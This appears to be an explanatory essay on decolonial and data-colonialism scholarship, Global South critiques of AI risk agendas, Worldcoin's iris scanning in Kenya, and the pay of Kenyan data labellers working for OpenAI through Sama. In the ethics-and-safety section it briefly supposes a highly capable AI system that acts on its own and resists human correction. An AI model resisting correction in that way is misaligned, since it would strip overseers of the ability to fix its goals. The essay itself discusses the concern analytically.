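# Decolonial AI and data-colonialism scholarship and Global South critiques of AI risk agendas

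## What is decolonial scholarship on AI, and which risk agendas does it criticise?

Decolonial scholars of artificial intelligence argue that the data and AI industries continue patterns of power that began under European colonial rule. They work in media studies, sociology, law, philosophy and computer science, and most of their scholarship on AI dates from the late 2010s onwards. They ask who supplies the data, labour and minerals behind AI and who earns from them, on whom companies test new systems, and which governments and firms decide what counts as a danger. On that last question they disagree with much of AI ethics and AI safety, which developed mainly in North America and Europe. Campaign groups use much of the same vocabulary, and governments of developing countries make complaints at the United Nations that can sound similar, but the three should be distinguished because their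 aims can differ. A minister who wants more computing power for the country, for example, may not object to the industry that a scholar calls colonial.

### Colonialism and coloniality

Under colonialism, a foreign state governs a territory, takes its resources and directs its people's work. Most European empires ended in the decades after 1945, but the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano argued that the hierarchy of race, work and knowledge they had built outlasted them. He called this hierarchy coloniality and distinguished it from colonialism, the formal political order, in *Coloniality and Modernity/Rationality* (Quijano, 2007), an essay first published in Spanish in the early 1990s.

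In Kenya, for example, British rule ended in 1963, but English remained the language of secondary school and university. A Kenyan child still needs it to get ahead, even though no colonial government enforces it. Quijano argues that in such cases colonisers first suppressed local ways of knowing, then taught their own selectively, until European culture became attractive because it gave access to power.

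Two of Quijano's other claims matter for AI. The first is that colonial rule sorted the world's people into races and assigned work by race, with wages for some and slavery or serfdom for others, and that today's division of labour still reflects this. The second is that Europeans treated themselves as the people who study and everyone else as objects of study. Writers on AI draw on the first claim when they discuss who labels training data and for what pay, and on the second when they ask whose values go into a model's tests. Quijano did not think coloniality explained all exploitation, but he called it the most general form of domination in the world. A concept that broad is hard to prove wrong, so it is more useful as a source of specific questions than as a finding.

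Two related theories are dependency theory and decolonial theory. The economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer pioneered dependency theory in the 1950s and 1960s. It holds that poor countries stay poor because they export raw materials to rich countries and buy back manufactured goods on terms the rich countries control. *A Closer Look at the Global South* (Hogan and Patrick, 2024) explains the theory clearly. Decolonial theory holds that independence removed colonial rulers but left their hierarchies of economy, language and knowledge in place, so dismantling those hierarchies is a separate task.

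Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) brought decolonial thinking to AI researchers in *Decolonial AI*. Shakir Mohamed and William Isaac worked at DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and Marie-Therese Png at Oxford, so part of the critique came from inside a leading AI company. Their term "algorithmic coloniality" refers to colonial patterns reproduced in algorithms and in how people build, test and govern AI. It extends "data colonialism", Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias's thesis that taking data from human life is a new colonial seizure of resources. Mohamed, Png and Isaac also warn that one of their own tools, a map of powerful centres and weak peripheries, can reduce real lives to "the West and the rest", and that scholars who use it can slip into speaking for the oppressed.

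### The dispute over "Global South"

The American activist Carl Oglesby apparently coined the phrase "Global South" in 1969, in an article on the Vietnam War. It spread after 1980, when an international commission under Willy Brandt, the former West German chancellor, drew a line on the world map between richer and poorer countries. People now use it loosely to mean the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Pacific. These are roughly the members of the Group of 77, the negotiating bloc that developing countries formed at the UN in 1964 and that has since grown to 134 states.

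Many people dislike the term "Global South". Patrick and Huggins (2023), in *The Term “Global South” Is Surging. It Should Be Retired*, point out that it groups Malaysia, with an income per head of $28,150 after adjusting for prices, with Zambia, at $3,250. Countries in the group also vote differently on war and peace. When the UN General Assembly demanded that Russia withdraw from Ukraine, more than 60 percent of them sided with Ukraine and about a third abstained. Nine months later, Stewart Patrick took a more favourable view of the term in a piece with Erica Hogan, which treats it as the name of a shared grievance about the world economy. They cite good evidence for this. In December 2022 the Assembly voted on a resolution for a "new international economic order", and the split followed Brandt's line almost exactly, with only Türkiye abstaining. The two votes are compatible because developing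 countries agree on trade, finance and technology transfer but disagree on security. AI raises both economic and security questions.

China is the hardest country to place in the Global South. It negotiates alongside the Group of 77 (the bloc signs its statements "the Group of 77 and China") but is also home to some of the world's largest AI companies. Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, notes that some writers see China's Digital Silk Road, a programme of infrastructure abroad, as neocolonial, while others see a real alternative to Western domination. India competes with China to lead the same group of countries. Radiya-Dixit and Christin (2025), in *Same Stereotypes, Different Term?*, interviewed 20 people who work on AI ethics and global politics. A South African participant said that China supplies internet cables in Africa and gets to set the terms of discussion. "Their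 Global South and our Global South is not the same," she told them. The sample was small and entirely English-speaking, but 18 of the 20 had used the term "Global South" in their own published material, several because Western reviewers and funders expect it.

Some scholars use "Global South" in a second sense, to mean marginalised people anywhere, including poor or Indigenous communities in rich countries. In this sense, a Southern government can help marginalise the people the term describes. A Black Brazilian participant in the same interviews said that the label sometimes stands for white elites in São Paulo, and that lower castes in India are often closer to Black Brazilians in experience. A scholar who speaks for the South in this sense may therefore mean different people than a diplomat who speaks for it at the UN.

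### Ethics, safety and the larger risks

AI ethics is research and policy on the harms AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Most governments and laboratories use "AI safety" to mean research and policy on preventing harm from highly capable AI, including misuse and loss of human control. The boundary between the two is disputed. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) also classes ethical, economic and environmental harms from advanced models as safety issues, which would include much of what others call ethics.

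AI ethics and AI safety researchers can object to the same system for different reasons. Mohamed and colleagues describe a 2019 study of an algorithm that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It scored patients by their predicted medical costs. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, Black patients scored too low and missed out on care they needed. AI ethics researchers would call this racial discrimination and ask who chose cost as the measure and why nobody affected had a say. A safety researcher would notice that the designers wanted to find sick patients but gave the algorithm the target of predicting cost, and got exactly what they had specified. In this case people found the error and could change the target. Safety researchers fear the same gap between target and intention in a system capable enough to act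 on its own and resist correction.

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of societies. Existential risk is narrower, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. The conquest of the Americas was catastrophic for the societies there but not existential for humanity. Quijano estimates that about 65 million people died in the Aztec, Maya, Caribbean and Inca areas in under 50 years, from forced labour, violence and disease. His figure is at the high end of historians' estimates, but whole societies collapsed even if the lower estimates are right. A reader who starts from that history may well ask why existential risk should get the most attention.

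### The agenda under criticism

The "AI risk agenda" here means the dangers that leading states, laboratories and institutes treat as the priority for AI policy. Parts of it appeared in the Asilomar principles of 2017, an early set of guidelines that Mohamed and colleagues criticised in 2020. In their reading, the risk sections focused on autonomous weapons and the safety of human-level AI. They called both subjects critical, but objected that the drafters had overlooked how people in conflict zones in developing countries are the first to face such dangers, and had not asked whose values the principles represented.

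Governments took up the agenda in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration that warned of serious, even catastrophic, harm from the most capable models. The signatories included China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so the declaration was not purely Western, although a Western government called the meeting and set its subject. Further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026.

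The Bletchley summit also prompted governments to set up national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Segun and colleagues list institutes in the United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Canada, and in 2025 they found no dedicated institute in Africa. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one dropped "safety" from its name a few months later.

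The summit's other product was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The first full edition, in January 2025, sorted the dangers of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- *Malicious use* covers people who deliberately turn AI to harm, for instance in cyberattacks, fraud or the making of biological weapons.
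- *Malfunction* covers harm that nobody intended. Biased decisions belong here, and so does loss of human control.
- *Systemic risk* covers what wide use of AI does to a society or an economy, such as job losses, environmental damage, and the concentration of AI research in a few countries.

That list includes both bias and global inequality, so a critic cannot fairly say that the agenda leaves them out. The argument has to be about how institutes, money and summits are divided among these dangers. Segun and colleagues argue this way. They call the report the gold standard in its field and apply its categories to African cases, including police facial recognition in Uganda, but warn that a growing focus on technical questions may draw attention away from social and economic harm.

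AI companies wrote frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In each, the company names dangerous capabilities, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and describes how it will test its models for them and what safeguards it will add if a model has them. The thresholds for these capabilities don't cover low pay for data workers or poor performance in Yoruba. The company sets the thresholds itself and, for the most part, also judges whether a model has crossed them.

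### The United Nations venues

The host decided whom to invite to the summits. Every state has a vote in the General Assembly, which has produced its own texts and set up its own bodies on AI since 2024.

- *March 2024.* The Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, on safe and trustworthy systems for sustainable development, without a vote. The United States introduced it after talks with more than 120 countries, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*.
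- *July 2024.* The second resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), called for financing, training and technology transfer for developing countries. China introduced this one, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts draft resolution to bridge AI gap* (2024).
- *September 2024.* States adopted the Global Digital Compact, a framework for cooperation on digital technology. In its section on AI, which appears in the ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, they promised a scientific panel and a global dialogue.
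- *August 2025.* The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up both bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, no more than two of one nationality, and reports once a year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets for up to two days a year and is open to all states.
- *February 2026.* The Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, as the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records.
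- *July 2026.* The Panel released a preliminary report on 1 July, and the first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.
- *2027.* The second Dialogue will meet in New York. States will also review the Compact, and Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, expects the scope of that review to decide how much say poorer countries get.

None of these bodies can bind a government or a company, and the Assembly excluded military AI, one of the subjects on which Mohamed and colleagues thought developing countries had most at stake, from the work of both the Panel and the Dialogue. Catastrophic risk, however, does receive attention. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, said at the release of its preliminary report that science cannot currently guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific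 panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Two questions recur below. The first is whether decolonial scholarship shaped the positions that developing countries take in these venues. Similar wording does not prove that it did, because the Group of 77 was already drawing on dependency theory in 1964, half a century before anyone wrote about data colonialism. The second is whether decolonial scholars accept that AI could cause a catastrophe or regard that claim as another Western priority.

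## What does the data-colonialism argument claim, and does the comparison hold?

Data colonialism, the best-known theory in this literature, comes from the media scholars Nick Couldry of the London School of Economics and Ulises Mejias of the State University of New York at Oswego. They set it out in a 2018 article, *Data colonialism*, and expanded it in two books, *The Costs of Connection* (2019) and *Data Grab* (2024). They claim that companies now treat daily life as European empires treated land, by taking it as a resource and then making the taking seem normal.

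### The argument, step by step

Data doesn't exist until somebody makes it. Mejias and Couldry (2019), in *Datafication*, define it as what people get when they abstract the world into categories and measures. A walk to the shops leaves no data unless a phone logs it, and the phone logs it only because a company decided that location was worth recording. The data-colonialism argument therefore begins with an act of appropriation. Business writers often call data the new oil, but oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, object to the comparison because it makes appropriation look like simple discovery.

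A company that wants a steady supply of data also needs people to live in ways that produce it. Couldry and Mejias call the resulting ties between people and institutions "data relations". A driver who can get fares only through an app that records every trip is in a data relation, as is a pupil whose school sets homework on a commercial platform. They base the idea on Karl Marx's account of labour, in which employers turn work into standard hours that they can buy. They think something similar now happens outside work, while people rest or talk to friends, and they expect data relations to become as ordinary as having a job.

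They call the businesses that collect and use the data the "social quantification sector". It includes device makers such as Apple and Samsung, platforms such as Google, Facebook and China's WeChat, and data brokers such as Acxiom, which compile and sell personal records. It also includes Netflix, Uber, the security contractor Palantir and, as a marginal case, any firm that tracks its own warehouses. This broad definition covers practices that a study of social media would miss, but it also includes most large companies, which makes it hard to say who the colonisers are.

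The last step concerns how colonisers justified conquest by claiming to know better than the people they conquered. Couldry and Mejias illustrate this with Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who defended the conquest of the Americas in a 1950 book. Schmitt admitted that the conquerors had broken the existing legal order, but he argued that Europe's superior science justified them, so that a scientific survey of an unknown land gave a true title to it. In his account, the seizure came first and the law that recognised it came later. Couldry and Mejias see the same sequence today, in which companies began to monitor people continuously, promising better knowledge through big data, and legislators then regulated the practice without asking whether to allow it.

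For this reason Couldry and Mejias expect little from privacy law. They say that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, in force since 2018, relies on consent, which is almost impossible to apply when companies draw inferences from so much combined data. That overstates the role of consent, which is one of the regulation's six legal grounds for processing data. Their deeper objection is that continuous monitoring damages a person's autonomy whether or not the person agreed to it. They even oppose paying people for their data, since payment would make the collection look legitimate.

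### Why "colonialism" and not "surveillance capitalism"

The geographers Jim Thatcher, David O'Sullivan and Dillon Mahmoudi had already used "data colonialism" as a metaphor, but Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. They define colonialism by its long-run function, which was to dispossess people of resources, make the dispossession normal and so feed the growth of capitalism. Mollema (2024), in *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure*, lists the four components Couldry and Mejias find in colonialism: the appropriation of resources, unequal social relations that secure the appropriation, unequal shares in the resulting wealth, and ideologies that justify the arrangement. The list doesn't include foreign rule or physical violence, so the data industry can qualify as colonial, although most of it couldn't under a definition that required a foreign government.

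The main rival to Couldry and Mejias's account is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which covers many of the same companies. Zuboff argues that firms such as Google collect far more data about behaviour than they need to improve their services, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions to advertisers. In her view, a firm that collects data with permission, and only to improve its product, is practising ordinary capitalism. Couldry and Mejias doubt that anyone can separate the two, because companies work to blur what users have permitted and why. They also think Zuboff looks at too few firms over too short a period. Their account covers a warehouse that times its workers' every movement but sells nothing to advertisers, a case her main account leaves out.

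The disagreement affects the remedy. Regulators can reform a few rogue companies if those are the problem, but reforming Google would leave most of the problem in place if it comes from a 500-year pattern of seizing each new resource that capitalism needs.

### Three related theses

Other scholars use similar words for different complaints. Michael Kwet's *Digital Colonialism* (2019) focuses on ownership. Using South Africa as his case, he argues that American corporations control the software, hardware and network connections that other countries depend on, which lets them charge rent, watch users and help American intelligence agencies watch them too. Kwet wants free software and decentralised networks that people run for themselves. *In Consideration of Indigenous Data Sovereignty* (Roberts and Montoya, 2023) notes that some writers treat data colonialism as a part of digital colonialism,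 which also covers hardware and internet access.

In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that technology companies present social problems as technical ones and sell African countries systems built for other places. She says these systems fit badly, make it hard for local products to compete, and leave the countries dependent on foreign software. She also criticises Africans in the industry who call the continent "data rich", because the phrase treats people as a raw material.

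The Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte treats knowledge as the main issue in *Data Epistemologies, the Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* (2019). Mollema summarises her model as tracing Quijano's coloniality through the economy, politics, feeling, nature and technology. When officials accept only data as evidence, they impose one way of knowing on everybody, and people whose lives fit poorly into the categories lose standing. A government can do this to its own citizens with software written in its own country.

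If a country replaced Google and Microsoft with national companies, much of Kwet's complaint about American power would no longer apply, though he would still want users to have control. Birhane's objection would weaken if the new companies worked on problems that local people had defined. The objections of Ricaurte and of Couldry and Mejias could remain in full, because the national companies might collect exactly the same data. A minister who demands digital sovereignty is therefore closer to Kwet than to Couldry and Mejias, who made the term "data colonialism" famous.

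### Worldcoin in Kenya

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, co-founded Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency and identity project. Its operators scan people's irises with a device called the Orb and give each person a digital ID, meant to show online that the holder is a human, not an AI. Mureithi (2024), in *Five Things to Learn from Kenya's Inquiry into Worldcoin's Activities*, reports that Worldcoin began collecting data in Kenya in 2021, launched there fully in July 2023 and gave people who signed up about $54 in cryptocurrency. The government suspended it on 2 August. Mwananchi's *MPs censure Eliud Owalo over misleading report* says the company's chief executive, Alex Blania, told members of parliament that about 350,000 Kenyans had registered by then.

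Most of the argument's steps fit. The Orb turned irises into data that hadn't existed before. The organisations behind it included two companies named Tools for Humanity, one American and one German, as well as entities in the Cayman Islands and the British Virgin Islands and a Kenyan agent. The project was also justified in the name of all humanity. It was supposed to help people tell humans from AI, support "global democratic processes" and perhaps one day deliver a universal basic income. The concept of data relations fits less well, because one scan for one payment looks more like a sale than the gradual absorption of daily life that Couldry and Mejias describe.

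In *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias compare the terms of service that internet users accept unread to the Requerimiento, a declaration that Spanish conquerors read out to Indigenous people from 1513. It told them to submit or face war, in a language they didn't understand. The comparison closely fits the case in Kenya, where the agents who operated the Orb often installed the app and agreed to its terms for users.

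That finding comes from the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), a case that the Katiba Institute, a constitutional rights group, brought with four other organisations. The company argued that it had submitted a privacy risk assessment and that people had taken part voluntarily and with enough information. Justice Roselyne Aburili found instead that the companies had begun collecting data before registering, had done no proper assessment, and had sent data abroad without showing that they met the legal conditions. She also found the consent invalid, because the operators explained too little and the tokens lured "desperate and poor Kenyans". She gave the companies seven days to delete the data under the supervision of Kenya's data protection commissioner. The commissioner confirmed the deletion in January 2026, according to Capital News'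 *ODPC Confirms Deletion of Kenyans’ Biometric Data by Worldcoin* (2026).

Ordinary privacy law explains nearly all of this. The main findings rest on Kenya's Data Protection Act and the constitutional right to privacy, which would apply equally to a Kenyan firm and have already been applied to the Kenyan state. The applicants relied on a 2021 ruling in which the same court found that the government had skipped the required risk assessment before rolling out a national identity card. The judge also allowed for Worldcoin's return, since she banned the collection only where the companies lacked an adequate assessment, proper registration or valid consent. Capital News reports that Worldcoin wants to come back. Couldry and Mejias would presumably object even if it met every condition.

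The colonial comparison is more useful for asking why this happened in Kenya. A parliamentary committee found that Kenyans made up as much as 25 percent of Worldcoin's registrations worldwide, according to Mariblock's *Over 350,000 Kenyans signed up for Worldcoin crypto in one week*. Kenya has less than 1 percent of the world's population. Poverty and weak enforcement are plausible reasons, and the committee said the company appeared to have exploited a weak legal framework. Mureithi adds a more ordinary reason, which is that Kenya is a world leader in cryptocurrency trading between individuals, so a project offering free tokens had a ready audience there.

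The company's conduct also only partly supports the comparison. In June 2022 the commissioner told it to restrict its data processing. In September its lawyers replied that it would carry on, and it did. A scholar of colonialism would expect such contempt for a poorer country's regulator. However, authorities in Spain, France and Britain were also looking into Worldcoin, so its legal troubles weren't limited to poor countries. Mutung’u, Martin and Brewczyńska (2026) offer a different explanation in the title of their paper, *Regulatory entrepreneurship’s threat to digital sovereignty*. Legal scholars use "regulatory entrepreneurship" for a business plan that depends on changing the law, often by first growing quickly in a legal grey area, as Uber did in rich cities. The term explains the defiance without reference to empire, but it doesn't explain why the people scanned were so often poor.

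Kenyans described the affair in several ways. CoinGeek's *Kenyan lawmakers want Worldcoin fully shut down over espionage* reports that the parliamentary committee called it espionage and "a threat to statehood", which is a complaint about sovereignty. The campaign groups argued in court about privacy, consent and dignity. After the deletion, Nora Mbagathi, who directs the Katiba Institute, said that companies treat people, especially in Africa, as "an extractable data source". Her remark comes closest to Couldry and Mejias's argument, but the court case had succeeded without that argument.

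Competition law has little bearing on Worldcoin, which was a newcomer, but it does apply to the big platforms. In a 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books, Couldry and Mejias called the market for personal data a monopsony, meaning a market with very few buyers. Competition authorities can act against powerful buyers without a theory of colonialism. Couldry and Mejias answer that recent European laws try to make data markets fairer, while they object to the ever-increasing extraction itself.

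### Objections and replies

Historic colonialism involved conquest, slavery and mass death, while opening a social media account involves none of these. In *Interview with Nick Couldry* (2025), Alves and Morato asked Couldry what kind of force data colonialism uses instead. He replied that some of it is violent, citing workers in Africa and Latin America who look at abusive images all day for very low pay. He said most dealings with platforms are peaceful because centuries of capitalism have trained people to accept terms they can't change. He added that the United States now uses tariff threats and other pressure against regulators who try to constrain its technology companies in places such as Brazil and the EU.

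The reply shows that the data industry involves coercion, but not that the coercion is colonial, unless one already accepts a definition of colonialism that leaves out conquest. The losses also differ. A farmer evicted by settlers loses the farm, whereas a Kenyan whose iris Worldcoin scanned keeps the iris but loses control over a copy of it. Google once said that data is more like sunlight than oil, which Couldry and Mejias dismiss as a way of avoiding questions about privacy. They are right about that, but Google was also right that using data doesn't use it up.

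One objection to the data-colonialism argument is that people in London and Los Angeles give up their data too, and few of them would call themselves colonised. Couldry and Mejias's thesis does cover everyone, and they told D'Alton that people like themselves may even benefit, since they order from gig workers and never see the violent videos that someone in the Philippines has removed. They say the harm falls hardest on the groups that colonialism hurt before. This is a good reply because it turns a problem of definition into a claim that researchers can check. But if the important fact is who suffers most, then extracting data from everybody can't be what makes the system colonial.

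China poses a related problem. Foreign powers seized Chinese territory in the nineteenth century, yet Chinese companies now collect enormous amounts of data at home and abroad. Couldry and Mejias (2022) argue that the thesis covers China as well as North America and Europe, and they have included Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent in their account since 2019. In the 2025 interview Couldry called the United States "one pole" of data colonialism, which allows for another. Their account handles China better than Kwet's, which is about an American empire. But when a Chinese company collects data from Chinese citizens, no foreign power is involved. Many people would call that surveillance or exploitation, and calling it "colonialism" adds little.

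Some critics share Couldry and Mejias's politics but find their theory too Western. Densua Mumford, in *Data Colonialism: Compelling and Useful, but Whither Epistemes?* (2022), asks what has become of other ways of knowing. Stefano Calzati, in *Decolonising "Data Colonialism"* (2021), objects that a single account of the whole world repeats the universalism that decolonial thinkers criticise. Roberts and Montoya make the more practical point that Couldry and Mejias leave out Indigenous data sovereignty, the right of Indigenous peoples to own and control data about their members, knowledge and lands.

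Couldry responded in 2025 by calling Quijano and the Argentine-Mexican philosopher Enrique Dussel essential guides, along with Achille Mbembe of Cameroon and Ngũgĩ wa Thiong'o of Kenya. He also stressed his work with Ricaurte in Tierra Común, a network they founded with Mejias. The 2019 article does cite Quijano and Dussel, but it also devotes a whole section to Schmitt. Couldry also left part of the criticism unanswered. Indigenous data sovereignty is a set of working rules under which a community may collect data and decide who uses it. Couldry and Mejias want to challenge continuous collection itself, and they reject individual ownership of data as a solution. They would need to explain why collective ownership is different.

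Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, has spent two decades doing fieldwork in places such as Brazil and India. In *A Tech-Optimist Global South*, she calls it paternalism when Western academics who use Google and Apple every day warn poorer people against doing the same. Her criticism applies to much of this literature, though she doesn't name Couldry and Mejias. In a year-long project with the UN refugee agency in Brazil, she found that refugees badly wanted digital opportunities. One Venezuelan woman hoped to tell the story of her illness on Instagram and TikTok so that others with the same condition would feel less alone. Arora also cites a survey in which 80 percent of Indonesians were optimistic about AI's benefits, against 39 percent of Americans.

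Couldry and Mejias can reply that people may gain from a system that still treats them unfairly, as a worker with no better offer gains from a badly paid job. Couldry also said in 2025 that he doesn't dispute that AI is useful as a support for human knowledge. This answers the charge that they ignore benefits, but Arora's evidence raises a problem for their claim that the new order rests on force rather than choice. Some of the people she met had made a choice and could explain their reasons. Her survey figures are weaker evidence, because people's hopes for a technology reveal little about the terms on which they get it. It is unclear whether the Kenyan case involved force or choice. The judge saw desperate people and an irresistible offer, whereas Arora might see 350,000 adults who decided that $54 was worth a scan. Interviewing a good sample of them about what they understood and whether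 they would do it again would help to settle the question.

The last objection concerns the word "decolonise". In *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012), Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argue that decolonisation means giving land back to Indigenous peoples. They say that using the word for better schools or fairer research lets settlers feel innocent while keeping the land. Tuck and Yang wrote mainly about countries such as the United States, where the settlers never left. Elsewhere the word has long had other meanings. Mollema describes how Ngũgĩ used it for restoring colonised people's own languages and culture to the centre of their thinking. So Couldry and Mejias aren't misusing it when they speak of "decolonising data". But the objection exposes a gap in their theory. If people have literally been dispossessed, they should be owed something back. In Kenya, that was the deletion of their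 data. Couldry and Mejias speak broadly of resistance and of social, political and cultural change, but they don't explain what restitution would be for data that companies have already used to train a model or set a price.

### Which claims could be false

Several parts of the argument are claims about the world, and evidence could count against them.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
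| Extracting data is becoming the default way of doing business, well beyond technology companies | Accounts showing that most other firms earn little from it |
| A few companies and countries keep most of the value | Evidence that users and local firms in poorer countries keep a large share |
| The harm falls hardest on groups that colonialism hurt before | Similar harm to people on similar incomes with no such history |
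| Privacy law based on consent can't restrain the extraction of data | Rulings that make companies stop collecting, and that last |
| Industrial capitalism was possible only because of colonial profits | Economic histories in which those profits were a small part of investment |

The Kenyan ruling is modest evidence against the fourth claim. A judge used consent rules to get a large store of biometric data destroyed. But the ruling came nearly three years after the commissioner's first order, and The Standard's *Blow to Worldcoin as court orders deletion of data* notes that prosecutors had by then closed their inquiry without action. Economic historians still disagree about the fifth claim. Couldry and Mejias also predict that data colonialism is preparing a new stage of capitalism, but they say its outline isn't yet clear, so nobody can check the prediction.

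Whether all this is literally colonialism depends on how the word is defined. Two people who agree on every fact about Worldcoin could still disagree if one defines colonialism by the taking of resources and the other by foreign rule. The word is useful when it leads researchers to ask why a company tested its product in Nairobi and who owns the result. It does harm when people use it instead of answering those questions, or when it makes a Kenyan with a crypto wallet and a Taíno under Spanish rule sound like victims of the same thing.

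## What does the evidence on data labour and other inputs to AI show?

Data labour is paid work labelling, ranking, checking or filtering the material that companies use to train and run AI. Couldry and Mejias write mainly about data that companies take from everybody, but data labour is a job with a wage, so researchers can measure who gets what. Much of the evidence comes from Kenya, especially from Sama, a San Francisco firm whose Nairobi staff helped make ChatGPT less toxic.

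### What data workers do

Some data workers label images, for example by drawing boxes around pedestrians in street photographs so that software for self-driving cars can learn to recognise them. Others compare two chatbot replies to the same question and choose the better one. A laboratory uses these choices to train a scoring model, then trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Other workers filter content by reading or watching violent and sexual material and tagging it, so that software can learn to block it. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into doing something harmful, so that its developers can fix the weakness.

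In 2020 the sociologist Antonio Casilli, with Paola Tubaro and Marion Coville, divided data labour into preparing AI, checking its output and impersonating it, where people secretly do work that a company sells as automatic. In his book *Waiting for Robots*, Casilli argues that automation mostly breaks jobs into small, badly paid tasks and moves them out of sight. This was more accurate in 2019, when the French edition appeared, than in 2026, when AI models do much of the checking themselves.

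Some data labour is done in rich countries. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) describes the people who ranked answers for an early Anthropic chatbot in 2022. All lived in the United States, about two-thirds were white, and over 70 percent had a degree.

AI laboratories usually hire data workers through a supplier. Some suppliers employ staff in an office, as Sama did. Others run websites, such as Appen and Microworkers, that offer piecework to people who count as self-employed. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025) identified 17 firms in the business, which together operate in 43 of Africa's 55 countries and have mostly North American and European clients. Six have their headquarters in Africa. Several firms may stand between a worker and the company that uses the work, and each can say another is responsible for working conditions.

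### What OpenAI paid and what the workers received

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a Time magazine investigation, covers the best-documented contract. Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four workers. From November 2021, OpenAI sent its contractor Sama tens of thousands of passages of text, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. About three dozen workers labelled them, and OpenAI used the labels to train a detector that it built into ChatGPT. Workers said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. All four interviewees said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. OpenAI said that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care.

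OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Dividing the workers' hourly take-home pay by that rate gives their share.

| Worker | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior labeller, lowest (Perrigo) | $1.32 | 10.6% |
| Junior labeller who met every target (Perrigo) | $1.44 | 11.5% |
| Senior checker who met every target (Perrigo) | $2.00 | 16.0% |
| Lowest pay according to Sama | $1.46 | 11.7% |
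| Highest pay according to Sama | $3.74 | 29.9% |

Most of the team were junior labellers, so a typical worker took home about a ninth of what OpenAI paid. Doubling that worker's take-home pay would have added roughly $1.40 to the hourly price, before tax. OpenAI could easily have afforded this, since it was in talks with investors at a valuation of $29 billion when the story appeared.

The workers' share doesn't measure Sama's profit. Sama said the $12.50 also covered its premises, staff benefits, checkers and team leaders, and the workers' figures are after tax, so part of the gap between the $12.50 and their pay went to other Kenyans and to the Kenyan state. The calculation also assumes that each billed hour bought one hour of one person's work, which may be wrong. OpenAI put the total value of the contracts at about $150,000. At $12.50 an hour, that pays for 12,000 hours, or about seven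 weeks of full shifts for each of three dozen workers, but the project ran from November to March. Either the workers spent only part of that time on it, or a billed hour covered more than one person's time. In the second case, their share was higher than the table shows.

Whether the pay was unfair depends more on what else the workers could have earned and how the job affected them than on their share of the price charged for their work. A small share doesn't show that the pay was unfair or colonial, since a cleaner in London may also receive a small part of what an agency charges.

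### Pay and harm beyond one contract

*Feeding the Machine* (2024), by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, draws on more than a decade of interviews and fieldwork. It calls AI an "extraction machine" that takes in labour, natural resources and human creativity and turns them into profit. It describes Mercy, who moderated posts for Meta in Nairobi and had to judge one every 55 seconds through a ten-hour shift. The book explains well how targets and surveillance shape a working day, but individual portraits can't show how common such conditions are.

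The Data Workers' Inquiry, led by the Berlin researcher Milagros Miceli, has workers do the research themselves. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes how the project helps them frame their own questions. The first group, about fifteen people from several countries, interviewed colleagues and published reports, films and comics. They could reach people who would never talk to an outsider, partly because many data workers have signed confidentiality agreements. But they chose their own subjects and contacts, so their findings can't show average conditions among data workers.

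Pidoux and colleagues surveyed 81 workers through the African Content Moderators Union, whose officers co-wrote the study. Of the 58 who answered a question about pay, 72 percent had earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590. Of the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress and 52 feared reprisals for speaking up. The survey probably overstates how bad the typical job is, because a union distributed it, most respondents had worked for Sama, and 83 percent were unemployed when they answered.

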